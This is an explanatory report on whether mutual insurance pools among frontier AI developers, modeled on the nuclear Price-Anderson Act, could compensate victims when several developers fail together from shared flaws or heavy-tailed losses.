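# Correlated failure across frontier AI developers and the limits of mutual insurance pools

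## How nuclear operators pool liability, and the pools proposed for AI

In a mutual pool, the firms that create a risk jointly pay for the losses any of them causes. Every large commercial nuclear reactor in the United States belongs to such a pool under the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957. Since 2024, several authors have proposed similar pools for frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable. They hope that a pool would have money ready for the victims of a catastrophe too large for one company to pay for, and that companies liable for one another's accidents would monitor one another.

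A pool spreads a loss well when its members fail separately. Frontier developers share data, training methods, safety techniques, hardware and suppliers, so one flaw or attack could hit several of them at once. Insurers call failures correlated when they occur together more often than independent failures would. This is a serious problem for a pool with only a handful of members, because the firms that are supposed to pay for one member's accident may have losses of their own from the same cause.

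### Insurance, mutuals and payment after the loss

Liability insurance pays the damages that a policyholder owes to other people. If an insured factory poisons a river, the insurer pays what the factory owes the fishermen downstream, up to the policy's limit. The factory pays a yearly premium for this coverage. The insurer can afford to pay claims because it has many policyholders and most of them cause no loss in a given year.

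Two weaknesses of this arrangement matter here. Insurance can make a policyholder less careful because somebody else will pay, which economists call moral hazard. Liability itself also gives a firm no reason to take further care to prevent harm beyond what it can pay for, because it can lose no more than its assets. Such a firm is called "judgment-proof" for the damages it cannot pay.

Policyholders, rather than shareholders, own a mutual insurer, so they bear its losses in bad years and have a direct interest in how their fellow members behave. Most insurers collect their money before anything goes wrong. A pool can also collect money after a loss through a retrospective assessment, which members must pay up to a limit fixed in advance. This costs members very little in quiet years, but the pool holds promises instead of cash, so it depends on members being able to pay when it calls for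 the money.

### The layers of the Price-Anderson Act

The American nuclear regime uses insurance first and assessments second. It starts with an unusually strong form of liability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), reactor owners must assume all liability for nuclear damages that courts award to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they must waive most of their legal defenses. Victims therefore have one party to pursue, and they cannot claim on their own insurance because all property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents.

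The first layer of money is private insurance. According to the July 2025 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, owners must carry $500 million of liability cover for each site, however many reactors it has. American Nuclear Insurers writes all of this cover on behalf of a group of American insurance and reinsurance companies. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site, or $3 for every $1,000 of cover.

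When an accident causes more than $500 million in damage, reactor owners pay an equal share of the excess for each reactor with a capacity of at least 100 megawatts, wherever in the country the accident happened. In August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*, limited this share to $158,026,000 per reactor for any one accident, with no more than $24,714,000 of that due in a single year. The annual limit protects the owners' finances, but the Congressional Research Service points out that it may delay payment to the public. Congress requires the Commission to raise both limits with inflation at least every five years. The Commission announced the last increase, from $131,056,000 per accident, in the Federal Register (2023).

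The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts 95 reactors in the pool, namely 94 operating ones and San Onofre Unit 1 in California, which no longer runs but still participates. Multiplying 95 by $158 million gives the second layer its size, about $15 billion. The count is of July 2025 and will move as plants open and close. (The same number appears in Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, but there it is a count of reactors under inspection and includes Palisades in Michigan, which had yet to restart.)

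Since the second layer consists of promises, the Commission checks that the owners can keep them. Each owner must show every year that it has a way to pay the assessment, such as a letter of credit, government securities in escrow, or certified accounts showing that it could have enough cash within three months. If an owner still does not pay, the Commission may pay on its behalf, take a lien on its property and begin suspending its license. These rules, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations, back the $15 billion promised by the pool's 95 participants.

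### One accident, followed through the layers

Suppose a reactor at a two-reactor site releases radiation and causes the public $6 billion in losses. American Nuclear Insurers pays the first $500 million, and it can start paying quickly. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes.

The remaining $5.5 billion, split across 95 reactors, comes to about $57.9 million each. The damaged plant's owner has two reactors and owes about $116 million, while a company with ten reactors in other states owes about $579 million. Because of the annual limit, every owner pays $24.7 million per reactor in each of the first two years and the remaining $8.5 million in the third. The pool can therefore raise only about $2.3 billion in a year, so some victims will wait for payment. A federal district court must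 approve a plan for which victims are paid first, as it must whenever payouts exceed 15 percent of the funds.

If the same accident cost $20 billion, each reactor would owe its maximum of $158 million plus a surcharge of up to 5 percent, about $7.9 million, for a total of up to $165.9 million. The two layers together would yield about $16.3 billion, though at the annual rate the last of the basic assessment would not arrive until the seventh year. Because their liability is capped, the owners would not be liable for the remaining $3.7 billion. Congress would have to decide whether to pay it, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from. For this reason, critics regard the cap as an unjustified subsidy to nuclear power. Supporters reply that under ordinary litigation victims might be paid later or not at all.

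The Three Mile Island accident produced the most claims under the Price-Anderson Act. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and litigation costs, out of the $140 million of private cover then available. No accident has caused damage to the public above this first layer of private insurance, so the second layer, the part that interests people who write about AI, has never been used to collect money after an accident.

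The limits apply to each accident separately, so the Act partly provides for several reactors failing together. The Congressional Research Service considers the case of three reactors at one site releasing radiation at once, as happened at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. The liability limit would rise to $47.8 billion, made up of one $500 million insurance policy and three full assessments of $15.8 billion. The same owners would supply the extra money, and could owe almost $500 million for each reactor in the country, three times as much as for a single accident. The arrangement is credible because 92 of the 95 reactors would be unharmed.

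### Friedman's shared residual liability

The proposal closest to the second nuclear layer is *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), by Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania. Friedman starts from the judgment-proof problem, arguing that no AI company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, or Hurricane Katrina, which cost an estimated $125 billion. He adds that companies racing each other to market have reason to skimp on safety even if all of them would prefer to slow down.

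Friedman proposes a statute under which, if one frontier company causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the other frontier companies must cover the rest. He takes the idea from state insurance guaranty associations, which step in when a member insurer becomes insolvent. The nuclear assessment is the same for every reactor, but Friedman would set each company's share in proportion to its riskiness, which regulators could estimate from its computing power use, the size of its models and its AI revenue. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation uses similar formulas to charge banks for deposit insurance. A safer company would owe less when a rival failed, and every company would have a reason to press its rivals to be careful.

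The obvious objection is moral hazard, because a company might take more risks if its competitors will pay for the harm. Friedman's main answer is an exhaustion threshold, under which the other companies pay nothing until the responsible company can pay no more. He also considers a fixed dollar trigger and a decision by a public authority as alternatives, because ruining a company might remove the people best placed to limit further harm or deliver its technology to a less scrupulous buyer. The other companies' payments could be loans that the responsible company must repay.

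In a hypothetical pool under this rule, five equally risky companies can each pay up to $25 billion. If one causes a $125 billion loss, it pays $25 billion and the other four split the remaining $100 billion, which uses up the $25 billion each can pay. If the same flaw causes an equal loss at a second company that month, the two companies pay $50 billion between them, leaving $200 billion for the other three. Each would owe about $67 billion but could pay only $25 billion.

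Friedman does not discuss this second case in this article or in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, the shorter version he wrote for the University of Oxford's law faculty. One company's catastrophe triggers the liability he proposes, and he treats the other companies throughout as solvent and uninvolved. He also proposes no equivalent to the nuclear owners' yearly proof that they can pay. He does expect companies to form mutuals to protect themselves against the new liability, as many large American law firms have done for professional negligence.

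He also expects them to develop and share alignment tools, which are techniques for detecting and restraining dangerous behavior in AI systems, because a tool that makes a rival safer would also reduce a company's own exposure. If every company relies on the same tool, each is less likely to fail, but an undetected fault in the tool becomes a fault in all of them.

### Trout's mandate and mutual

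In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout argues for a regime that follows the nuclear one more closely. Developers would bear strict liability, which does not depend on proof of fault, for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Only the developer would be liable, as only the reactor owner is for a nuclear accident, and the liability would be capped so that insurers could cover it. Trout doubts that raising the cap far above a figure such as $200 billion would make developers more careful. Developers would have to buy insurance, and government schemes would cover uninsurable risks.

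No single insurer would probably take on such a risk, and Trout expects insurers to pool their capacity, as the members of American Nuclear Insurers do. The alternative is a mutual modeled on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which nuclear utilities own and which insures them against damage to their own sites. Its members must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout reports that commentators have found the institute very effective, and it once helped bring about the dismissal of a utility's chief executive.

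Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, turns this into a recommendation about the market. Left alone, Trout argues, the AI industry is unlikely to produce the right kind of insurer, so lawmakers should require developers to carry insurance and should design the requirement with care. It would be narrow and deep, concentrating on the catastrophes that insurance policies typically exclude and leaving routine losses aside. It would bar "pure captives", insurers that a company sets up to insure only itself. The intended result is one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, covering a few major developers. (Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.)

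This mutual is meant mainly to reduce harm, whereas most insurance is meant to spread risk. Trout takes it as settled that insurance spreads risk, sets that benefit aside, and asks whether insurers can reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. An insurer with a few large clients and a great deal to lose has good reason to inspect them, fund safety research and refuse cover to the reckless. On this view, a mutual could be worth having even if it spread risk badly. Flaws shared across developers therefore weaken the case for a pool as a source of money much more than they weaken the case for it as an inspector. But a mutual that could not pay after a catastrophe would leave victims uncompensated, however diligent its inspections had been.

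Trout's 2024 paper covers pooling between insurers and focuses on how they behave, and it does not consider several members failing at once. The 2025 article lists the concentration of losses, along with their size and frequency, among the factors that determine how much effort insurers make and how effective that effort is.

### Five developers and 95 reactors

There is no official list of members for an AI pool. An American pool set up today would probably include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A wider definition might add Microsoft and Amazon, and perhaps Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba if American law could reach them, for a total of nine.

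Five members each paying the nuclear rate of $158 million would raise $790 million. To match the $15 billion in the second nuclear layer, each would have to promise $3 billion, or 19 times what an owner promises for a reactor. A loss the size of Hurricane Katrina would cost them $25 billion each. Some of these companies are rich enough to make promises on this scale, so having only five members does not by itself rule out a pool, but it makes the pool depend far more on each one. If three reactors failed and their owners could not pay, the nuclear pool would lose about 3 percent of its second layer, whereas a pool of five equal AI developers would lose 60 percent if three of them failed and could not pay.

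The nuclear pool is somewhat weaker than this comparison suggests, because many companies own more than one reactor. Fewer than 95 companies therefore back the pool, and an accident that ruined a large owner would remove several assessments at once. There are still many more reactor owners than frontier AI developers.

### Two kinds of shared loss

People who worry about AI insurance often have one of two situations in mind, and a pool of developers handles them very differently.

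Several developers in a pool could fail together. Suppose three companies train their models with a similar safety technique, and an attacker finds a way around it that works on all three. Criminals then use the models to attack hospitals and power grids. The shared weakness is a common cause, meaning one flaw, attack or event that makes several members fail. The three companies now owe damages at the same time, and the pool was relying on their money to help cover claims.

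In the other, a single developer's model fails for thousands of customers. For example, a company releases a faulty update, and accountants, clinics and software firms that rely on the model all make the same mistake in the same week. Insurers call this accumulation, meaning many claims from different customers that trace back to one supplier or model. It is a severe problem for the customers' insurers, because policies that looked unrelated produce claims together. For a pool of developers, however, it is one member's loss. That loss may be very large, but the other members are unharmed and can help pay for it.

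The Price-Anderson layers suit the second situation well. A nuclear accident produces many claims from one source; after Three Mile Island, insurers reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages alone. The assessment on the other owners covers claims that exceed one site's insurance, and it relies on those owners being able to pay.

One event can cause both accumulation and correlated failure. If a flaw shared by three developers also disrupts the work of all their customers, the customers' insurers face accumulation while the developers' pool faces correlated failure. A remedy for one does not automatically help with the other. An insurer of customers can limit how many of its clients depend on the same model, but a pool of frontier developers cannot be selective because it must include nearly all of them. This raises the question of whether the pool still helps if its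 members fail together.

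## What pooling does to independent losses and to shared ones

How much a pool helps its members depends on how much of their risk comes from shared causes. A standard statistical formula gives the uncertainty that remains after pooling, and a small model of shared shocks applies the same idea to estimate, in dollars, how much compensation victims would not receive.

### Why the average loss stays uncertain

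Suppose n companies agree to split all their losses equally, so that each pays the average of the n losses. Each company's own yearly loss has the same expected value and the same variance, σ². Variance measures how widely outcomes spread around the expected value, and its square root, the standard deviation, measures that spread in dollars. Splitting the losses doesn't change the expected value of each company's payment, but it makes the payment less uncertain, an effect economists call diversification.

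The size of the fall depends on the correlation, ρ, between the members' losses. Independent losses have a correlation of 0, and losses that always rise and fall in step have a correlation of 1. The variance of a total is the sum of the members' own variances plus a covariance, here ρσ², for every ordered pair of members. With n members there are n(n − 1) such pairs, so:

variance of the total loss = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

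Each member pays one nth of the total, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n²:

variance of the average loss = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If ρ is 0, the variance of the members' average loss is σ²/n, which shrinks toward zero as the pool grows. If ρ is 1, it is σ² however many members join. For anything in between, it is ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. New members shrink only the second term, so the variance never falls below ρσ². Each company's loss can be treated as the sum of a part that is the same for everyone, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own. When the members pool their losses, one company's good year offsets another's bad year in the separate parts, but averaging leaves the common part unchanged.

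The floor matters because somebody has to hold money against the remaining uncertainty. An insurer that cannot collect more from its policyholders after a bad year needs a cushion of capital (*Economic basis of insurance*, a manual from HMRC, the British tax authority). Cummins (2005), in *Should the Government Provide Insurance for Catastrophes?*, calculated how much capital keeps the chance of insolvency at a chosen level. For independent risks, the capital needed per policy falls to zero as the number of policies grows, although the total still rises. American car insurance comes close to this case. For dependent risks, the capital per policy stops falling at a floor set by the average covariance, which in the notation above is a multiple of σ√ρ. A pool that collects retrospective assessments faces the same floor, but its members hold the money instead of the insurer.

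### How many independent members a pool is worth

The formula gives a convenient way to compare pools. A pool of m independent members has an average loss with variance σ²/m. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for m gives the effective number of independent members:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.1, six members are equivalent to 6/1.5 = 4 independent members, and 95 members are equivalent to 95/10.4, or about 9. The effective number approaches 1/ρ as n grows, so it cannot exceed 10 at that correlation. The correlations in the table are illustrations, not estimates for reactors or AI developers.

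| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| 95 | 95 | 49 | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

Correlation reduces the effective size of a large pool proportionally more than that of a small one. A correlation of 0.1 cuts the effective size of the pool of six by a third and that of the pool of 95 by nine-tenths. The large advantage that 95 reactors seem to have over five or six AI developers therefore depends on reactors failing independently.

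*The Unholy Trinity* (Kousky and Cooke, 2009) considers a hypothetical insurer covering 10,000 homeowners, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $10,000 in a year, so expected claims are $1 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of total claims is about $99,500, and the insurer needs roughly $1.26 million, or $126 per policy, to keep its yearly chance of insolvency at 0.5 percent. If every pair of policies has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation rises to $3.15 million and the insurer needs $9.1 million, or $911 per policy. By the formula above, the 10,000 policies then spread risk only about as well as 10 independent ones. Kousky and Cooke estimate that a cautious homeowner with $20,000 of wealth would pay at most about twice the expected loss of $100, so nobody would buy the policy at $911.

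Correlations of this size can be hard to detect. When Kousky and Cooke compared 27 years of flood insurance claims in random pairs of American counties, the average correlation was 0.04, and for 91 percent of the pairs it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But when they compared the total claims of 500 random counties with those of 500 others, the average correlation was 0.71. Frontier developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, so nobody could show from past losses alone that the correlation between two developers is zero rather than 0.1. A claim that they are independent has to rest on evidence about what causes their failures.

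### Predictable losses and other companies' money

Pooling makes losses predictable, so that members can budget for them, and it uses many companies' money to cover one company's loss. These two services are easily confused. Variance measures how well a pool provides predictability, but it is a much weaker guide to whether the victims of a particular accident get their money.

An example shows how different the two services are. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes an industry mutual in which frontier AI companies would insure one another against catastrophic risk. The example uses that setting with invented numbers. Six companies each have a 1 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe that costs $30 billion, and each can pay at most $5 billion.

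A single company's expected loss is $300 million a year, with a standard deviation of about $3 billion. If the six are independent and split every loss equally, the standard deviation of each company's share falls to $1.2 billion, which is still four times the expected loss. With a correlation of 0.1 it is $1.5 billion. Even 95 independent members with the same risk would face a standard deviation about as large as the expected loss. In roughly 94 years out of 100 the six have nothing to pay, and in most of the others they together owe $30 billion. No company can budget for that as it does for staff or electricity, so a pool of catastrophes among a few companies should not promise predictable annual costs. Trout expects the premiums of a dedicated AI mutual to be high but affordable for the major developers.

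Bringing in other companies' money works much better. A company alone can pay only a sixth of its $30 billion catastrophe, but the six together can pay all of it. A pool does not need hundreds of members to do this, but the other members must still have money when one fails.

### The common-shock model

This model divides each member's risk into a shared part and an independent part. Let p be the yearly chance that a company causes a catastrophe, and let the common-cause share, β, be the fraction of that chance that comes from causes striking all members at once. Each year, a shared cause makes every member fail with probability βp, and each member separately has a probability (1 − β)p of causing a catastrophe on its own. If β is 0, members fail independently, and if β is 1, they only fail together. Each member's own risk is practically the same at every β, so varying β isolates the effect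 of failing together. Nuclear engineers estimate a similar fraction for reactor equipment.

When catastrophes are rare, β is almost equal to the correlation between two members' losses. With p at 1 percent and β at 10 percent, the correlation is 0.099. But β contains information that the correlation alone does not. If one company has a catastrophe, the chance that any given other company has one in the same year rises from 1 percent to about 11 percent.

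Kousky and Cooke call this tendency of losses to coincide at the extremes tail dependence, and they stress that correlation is a poor guide to it. Two normally distributed losses can have any correlation short of 1 and still have no tail dependence. Wind and flood damage in Florida, by contrast, are often independent, because a river can flood without much wind and a windstorm can pass without much rain, but a severe hurricane causes both. Insurers looking only at ordinary years would wrongly expect their wind and flood policies to diversify each other in a severe hurricane. AI developers could look independent in the same way if their routine failures are unrelated but they share a flaw that shows only in a disaster.

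The model makes the crude assumption that a shared cause strikes every member with full force. If a flaw struck only three of the six companies, they would owe $90 billion and the pool could pay $30 billion. Without a pool, the three could pay only $15 billion. The extra $15 billion would come from the unharmed members, and there are none when a cause strikes all six.

### Six companies and a $30 billion catastrophe

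Without a pool, each catastrophe leaves $25 billion unpaid after the responsible company has paid its $5 billion. Each of the six companies has a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year, so the expected unpaid loss is 6 × 0.01 × $25 billion, or $1.5 billion a year. This figure does not depend on β, because each company's victims can collect only from that company.

Now let the six pool their money. Assume that every member can pay its full $5 billion, including any that has just caused a catastrophe, an assumption that flatters the pool. The pool can then pay for one catastrophe a year in full and for nothing beyond it. If the members are independent, the steps are as follows:

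- The chance that no company has a catastrophe is 0.99 multiplied by itself six times, or 0.9415, so the chance of at least one is 0.0585.
- The expected number of catastrophes is 6 × 0.01 = 0.06.
- The expected number beyond the one that the pool can pay for is 0.06 − 0.0585, or 0.00148 before rounding.
- At $30 billion each, this leaves $44 million unpaid in an average year.

With β at 10 percent, there is a 0.1 percent chance a year that all six fail together. Their catastrophes cost $180 billion and the pool pays $30 billion, so $150 billion goes unpaid, which adds $150 million to the expected yearly unpaid losses. Each company also has a 0.9 percent chance a year of a catastrophe of its own. By the same steps as above, years in which two or more companies happen to fail separately add $36 million, for a total of $186 million.

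| Common-cause share (β) | Chance that all six fail together | Unpaid after shared catastrophes | Unpaid after separate catastrophes | Total unpaid per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | $0 | $44 million | $44 million |
| 10% | 0.1% | $150 million | $36 million | $186 million |
| 50% | 0.5% | $750 million | $11 million | $761 million |
| 100% | 1% | $1,500 million | $0 | $1,500 million |

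The total is close to 1,500β + 44(1 − β)², in millions of dollars. As β rises, the shared part grows in proportion, while the part from coincidence starts small and shrinks. Once β passes about 3 percent, shared causes account for most of the unpaid loss. A planner judging whether the pool will have enough money should therefore focus on β and spend little time on the chance that two companies suffer unrelated disasters in the same year.

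In the table, a pool of independent members removes 97 percent of the unpaid loss. The reduction is 88 percent at β = 10 percent and about half at β = 50 percent, and it reaches zero only at β = 100 percent. Each percentage point of β reduces the benefit by roughly one percentage point, so a pool is still well worth having when a moderate part of the risk is shared. Larger promises from the members would lower the unpaid loss further, at a cost that depends on the pool's design.

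A common test of an insurer's soundness would miss most of the difference between these cases, because it measures how often a pool falls short but not by how much. The European Union's Solvency II rules, which Kousky and Cooke use as their benchmark, require insurers to keep the yearly chance of insolvency below 0.5 percent. The six-member pool fails to pay in full in 0.15 percent of years if its members are independent and in 0.22 percent if β is 10 percent, so it passes comfortably in both cases. A shared catastrophe is rare enough that the pool stays within the limit, but the expected unpaid loss is four times as large when β is 10 percent.

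### What members can and cannot trade away

The example assumes equal shares and a simple rule, but the six might do better with a different contract. In *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, Borch (1962) studied contracts among insurers that cannot be improved for one member without harming another. Under every such contract, what a member finally pays depends only on the group's total loss, not on which member suffered the loss.

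An example with two companies shows why. Suppose there are two equally likely outcomes for the year, and the group loses $30 billion in both. In one, company A causes the loss and pays most of it, and in the other, company B does. If both companies dislike risk, each would rather pay a middling amount in either case than a large amount in one and a small amount in the other. They can agree to this at no cost to anyone else, and they keep gaining from such agreements until what each pays no longer depends on which company caused the loss. The risk of changes in the total remains, and members can only divide it among themselves, with those who tolerate risk better taking a larger share.

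Pooling therefore removes individual risk but only shares out aggregate risk. If one of the six companies fails, each pays $5 billion, so the failed company doesn't have to pay $30 billion alone. If all six fail, the losses total $180 billion, which no contract among them can reduce, and each company's equal share is $30 billion, the same as it would have owed without the pool.

Borch also found that insurers who trade risk at a market price, each pursuing its own advantage, will not in general reach the best arrangement, so they have to negotiate. This is awkward for AI developers, which differ in size and riskiness and compete with one another. Established insurers have much more practice, but the economists Lakdawalla and Zanjani observe that they do not spread catastrophe risk evenly among themselves, though Borch's theory suggests they should, and that transferring the risk seems expensive.

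Members of a pool cannot trade aggregate risk away among themselves, so they need outsiders to take some of it. Cass, Chichilnisky and Wu (1996), in *Individual Risk and Mutual Insurance*, analyzed an economy with both individual and aggregate risk. Mutual insurance policies pool the individual risk, and securities that pay a fixed sum if a specified event happens spread the aggregate risk among everyone willing to hold them. In a pool of AI developers, the mutual would cover losses from one company's own mistake, and something like these securities would have to cover losses from a flaw they all share.

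How widely a risk must be spread depends on its size and on which other risks it is correlated with. A company that insures against tornadoes in the American Midwest can pass its risk to a reinsurer, an insurer of insurers, that also covers Australia, because storms in the two places are unrelated. Cummins thought that events of around $100 billion might exceed what insurers and reinsurers could bear but would still be small relative to the world's securities markets. He thought that even those markets could not fully absorb some larger losses, such as an earthquake in Tokyo costing $2.1 trillion to $3.3 trillion.

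A pool of nearly all the frontier developers cannot spread their shared losses within the industry, but it can seek investors whose returns do not depend on AI. Cummins and Trainar (2009), in *Securitization, Insurance, and Reinsurance*, recommend turning to outside investors when losses grow so large and so correlated that traditional reinsurance becomes uneconomical. However, outside investors know much less about AI risk than the developers do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that this will limit the use of catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens.

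### When losses have no typical size

Every catastrophe in the example costs exactly $30 billion. Real catastrophes vary in size, and some kinds of loss are heavy-tailed, meaning that the few largest account for most of the damage. Under Kousky and Cooke's working definition, the chance that a loss exceeds a large amount x is about k/x^α, where k is a constant and α is the tail index. A smaller α makes enormous losses more likely. If α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, so the formula at the start of this section no longer applies. If α is 1 or less, even the mean is infinite, and the average of past losses tends to keep growing as records lengthen.

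If n companies have independent losses, each with a chance of about k/x^α of exceeding a very large x, their average loss exceeds x mainly when a single loss exceeds nx, because two enormous losses in the same year are far rarer than one. The chance that one of the n losses exceeds nx is about n × k/(nx)^α. The pooled average is therefore about n^(1 − α) times as likely to exceed x as one company's loss is.

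When α is 2, the chance of an extreme average loss across six companies is a sixth of the chance for one company alone. When α is 1.5, it is about 40 percent of the chance for one company, and when α is 1, the companies gain nothing by sharing. When α is 0.5, sharing makes an extreme loss about two and a half times as likely. Jaffee's *Commentary*, a 2006 response to Cummins, explains that with fat tails, each catastrophe may be so large that holding half of each of two risks can be more dangerous than holding all of one.

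Moderately heavy tails make the six-member pool much less effective, even when the companies are independent and share no flaws. Suppose the average catastrophe still costs $30 billion, but its size follows a Pareto distribution, the standard model of a heavy tail, with α at 1.5 and a minimum of $10 billion. Half of all catastrophes then cost less than $16 billion, but about one in five costs more than the $30 billion the pool can pay, and some cost far more. The expected unpaid loss rises from $44 million a year with a fixed size to about $700 million, nearly as much as if half the companies' risk had come from common causes. Without a pool it is still $1,500 million. An AI pool could therefore run short because of very large losses as easily as because of correlated ones, and the two can occur together.

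Nobody knows the tail index of AI catastrophes. Even for natural-hazard damage to American property between 1960 and 2007, Kousky and Cooke could not tell from the usual estimator whether only the variance was infinite or the mean was too.

*Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) reviews a series of proofs that when losses have an infinite mean, spreading them more widely increases the chance of exceeding any given amount. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) describes this effect as a diversification penalty. Companies facing such losses should therefore have little interest in sharing them. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) analyzes a theoretical market in which these companies at most swap whole losses and never divide them. Outsiders with a greater tolerance for risk can still take on losses to everyone's benefit, and companies whose losses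 have a finite mean do prefer to share them.

*On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (2025) points out that "riskier" has a different meaning in these results. When the mean is infinite, a loss can deviate from it only by being smaller, so deviation is no longer bad. In practice, the results also may not count against a pool of AI developers, because they concern companies that share losses without limit, while pool members would promise fixed maximum payments.

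If the most each member can pay is fixed, and joining the pool doesn't reduce it, pooling cannot increase the total that goes unpaid, however correlated or heavy-tailed the losses are. One company's spare money can cover another's shortfall, and if no company has money to spare, the unpaid total is the same as without a pool.

A judgment-proof company has little financial reason to join a pool voluntarily. In the original example, a company outside the pool pays $5 billion in the 1 percent of years when it causes a catastrophe, and the victims bear the rest of the loss. In a pool of independent members, it pays $5 billion whenever any member causes a catastrophe, which happens in almost 6 percent of years. Its expected payment rises from $50 million a year to about $293 million, and the victims receive the difference.

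*Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, by Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, models insurers with limited liability and heavy-tailed losses. These insurers may refuse to cover catastrophes or to join a reinsurance market, even though the market has enough capacity to share the risk fully. In the model, a central agency could coordinate them. The Price-Anderson Act goes further by making participation compulsory.

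## How independent nuclear accidents have been

Trout presents nuclear insurance as a successful precedent for AI. Part of the precedent's appeal is the belief that reactor accidents are rare and strike one reactor at a time. Accidents have been rare in the United States, but there have been too few to show whether they are independent. In Japan, one tsunami caused meltdowns in three reactors.

### The claims record

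According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald et al., 2021), a report prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Three Mile Island is the only significant nuclear event in the United States that has led to a liability claim. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident, according to the NRC. Insurers spent $71 million on claims and litigation. They also paid the plant's operator $300 million for damage to the plant under a separate property policy, according to ProgramBusiness' *Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*.

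The other claims were small. Between 1957 and the end of 2018, insurers responded to 243 reported incidents and spent about $371 million. Ten class actions accounted for about $291 million of that. Most claims came from workers exposed in single events, or from neighbors who blamed plants' routine low-level releases. Lawyers received more of the money than victims did, and Arceneaux and colleagues put legal and other expenses at nearly $15 for every dollar paid to claimants, excluding Three Mile Island and one disputed settlement. Radiation injuries can take decades to appear, so the number of claims may still rise.

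Private insurance covered all of this, so the industry-wide assessment remains untested. The assessment applies to harm caused since August 1, 1977, under the standard policy in *Appendix I* of the Code of Federal Regulations. Nobody has seen how quickly the owners of 95 reactors would pay it, or whether some would go to court instead.

### What so few accidents can show

American power reactors have had one major accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). If accidents happen at random at a constant rate, the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from about one in 200,000 reactor-years to one in 900. A fleet of 95 reactors would average one accident every 2,000 years at the lowest rate in that range and one every decade at the highest.

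Researchers get a larger sample by including foreign and less costly accidents. In 2017, Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette estimated in the journal Risk Analysis that the rate of accidents costing more than $20 million had settled at about 0.003 per reactor per year since the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, or just over one a year worldwide. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. They estimated a tail index of 0.5 to 0.6 for the costs, which implies an infinite mean. Owners could make their own position worse by sharing losses like these without limit, so the cap on assessments matters. They also estimated a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, before allowing for any safety improvements made since.

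Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque objected that the usual methods treat accidents as independent over time, although safety conditions carry over from one year to the next. Their model gives recent years more weight, and the Fukushima disaster made its estimate of the risk of a meltdown somewhere in the world in the following year ten times higher. A change that large from one accident shows that the estimate rests on very little data.

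Accident counts show even less about whether reactors fail together. Suppose, in the common-shock model with 95 reactors, that half of each reactor's annual risk, p, comes from causes that strike all of them (β = 50 percent). Lone accidents would then occur at a rate of 95 × 0.5p a year and shared ones at 0.5p, or 95 lone accidents for every shared one. The first accident would be a lone one, like Three Mile Island, about 99 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent if β were zero. Decades without a shared accident are therefore weak evidence that reactors are independent.

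Because nuclear accidents are rare, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also studies near misses. Its Accident Sequence Precursor program estimates how much each mishap raised the chance of damage to a reactor core. Arceneaux and colleagues report that in 2020 the ten-year trend was downward in six of the program's eight categories and flat in the other two. They also describe earlier plant studies in which earthquakes or fires sometimes contributed at least as much risk as failures inside the plant. A single earthquake can affect every reactor on a site.

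### The beta factor

Reactor designers duplicate equipment so that, for example, a second cooling pump can take over if the first fails to start. This works well only if the pumps fail independently. The beta-factor method, the simplest way to model common-cause failures, works like the common-shock model. Its parameter β is the fraction of a component's failures that come from causes that disable all the duplicates together.

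Suppose each of two pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If their failures are independent, both fail about once in a million attempts. If 5 percent of each pump's failures have a shared cause that disables both (β = 5 percent), both fail about 50 times in a million. A third pump would almost eliminate coincidences between independent failures, but the beta-factor method assumes that a shared cause disables all the pumps, so the 50 in a million would remain.

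Published values of β are mostly a few percent, but very uncertain. *Typical Common Cause?*, a blog post on reliability engineering, cites a generic distribution from the Commission's 1998 guidelines in which β is at most 5.2 percent at a 70 percent confidence level and at most 18.1 percent at 95 percent. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, gives values from 0.5 to 10 percent, depending on how well designers separate and diversify the duplicates.

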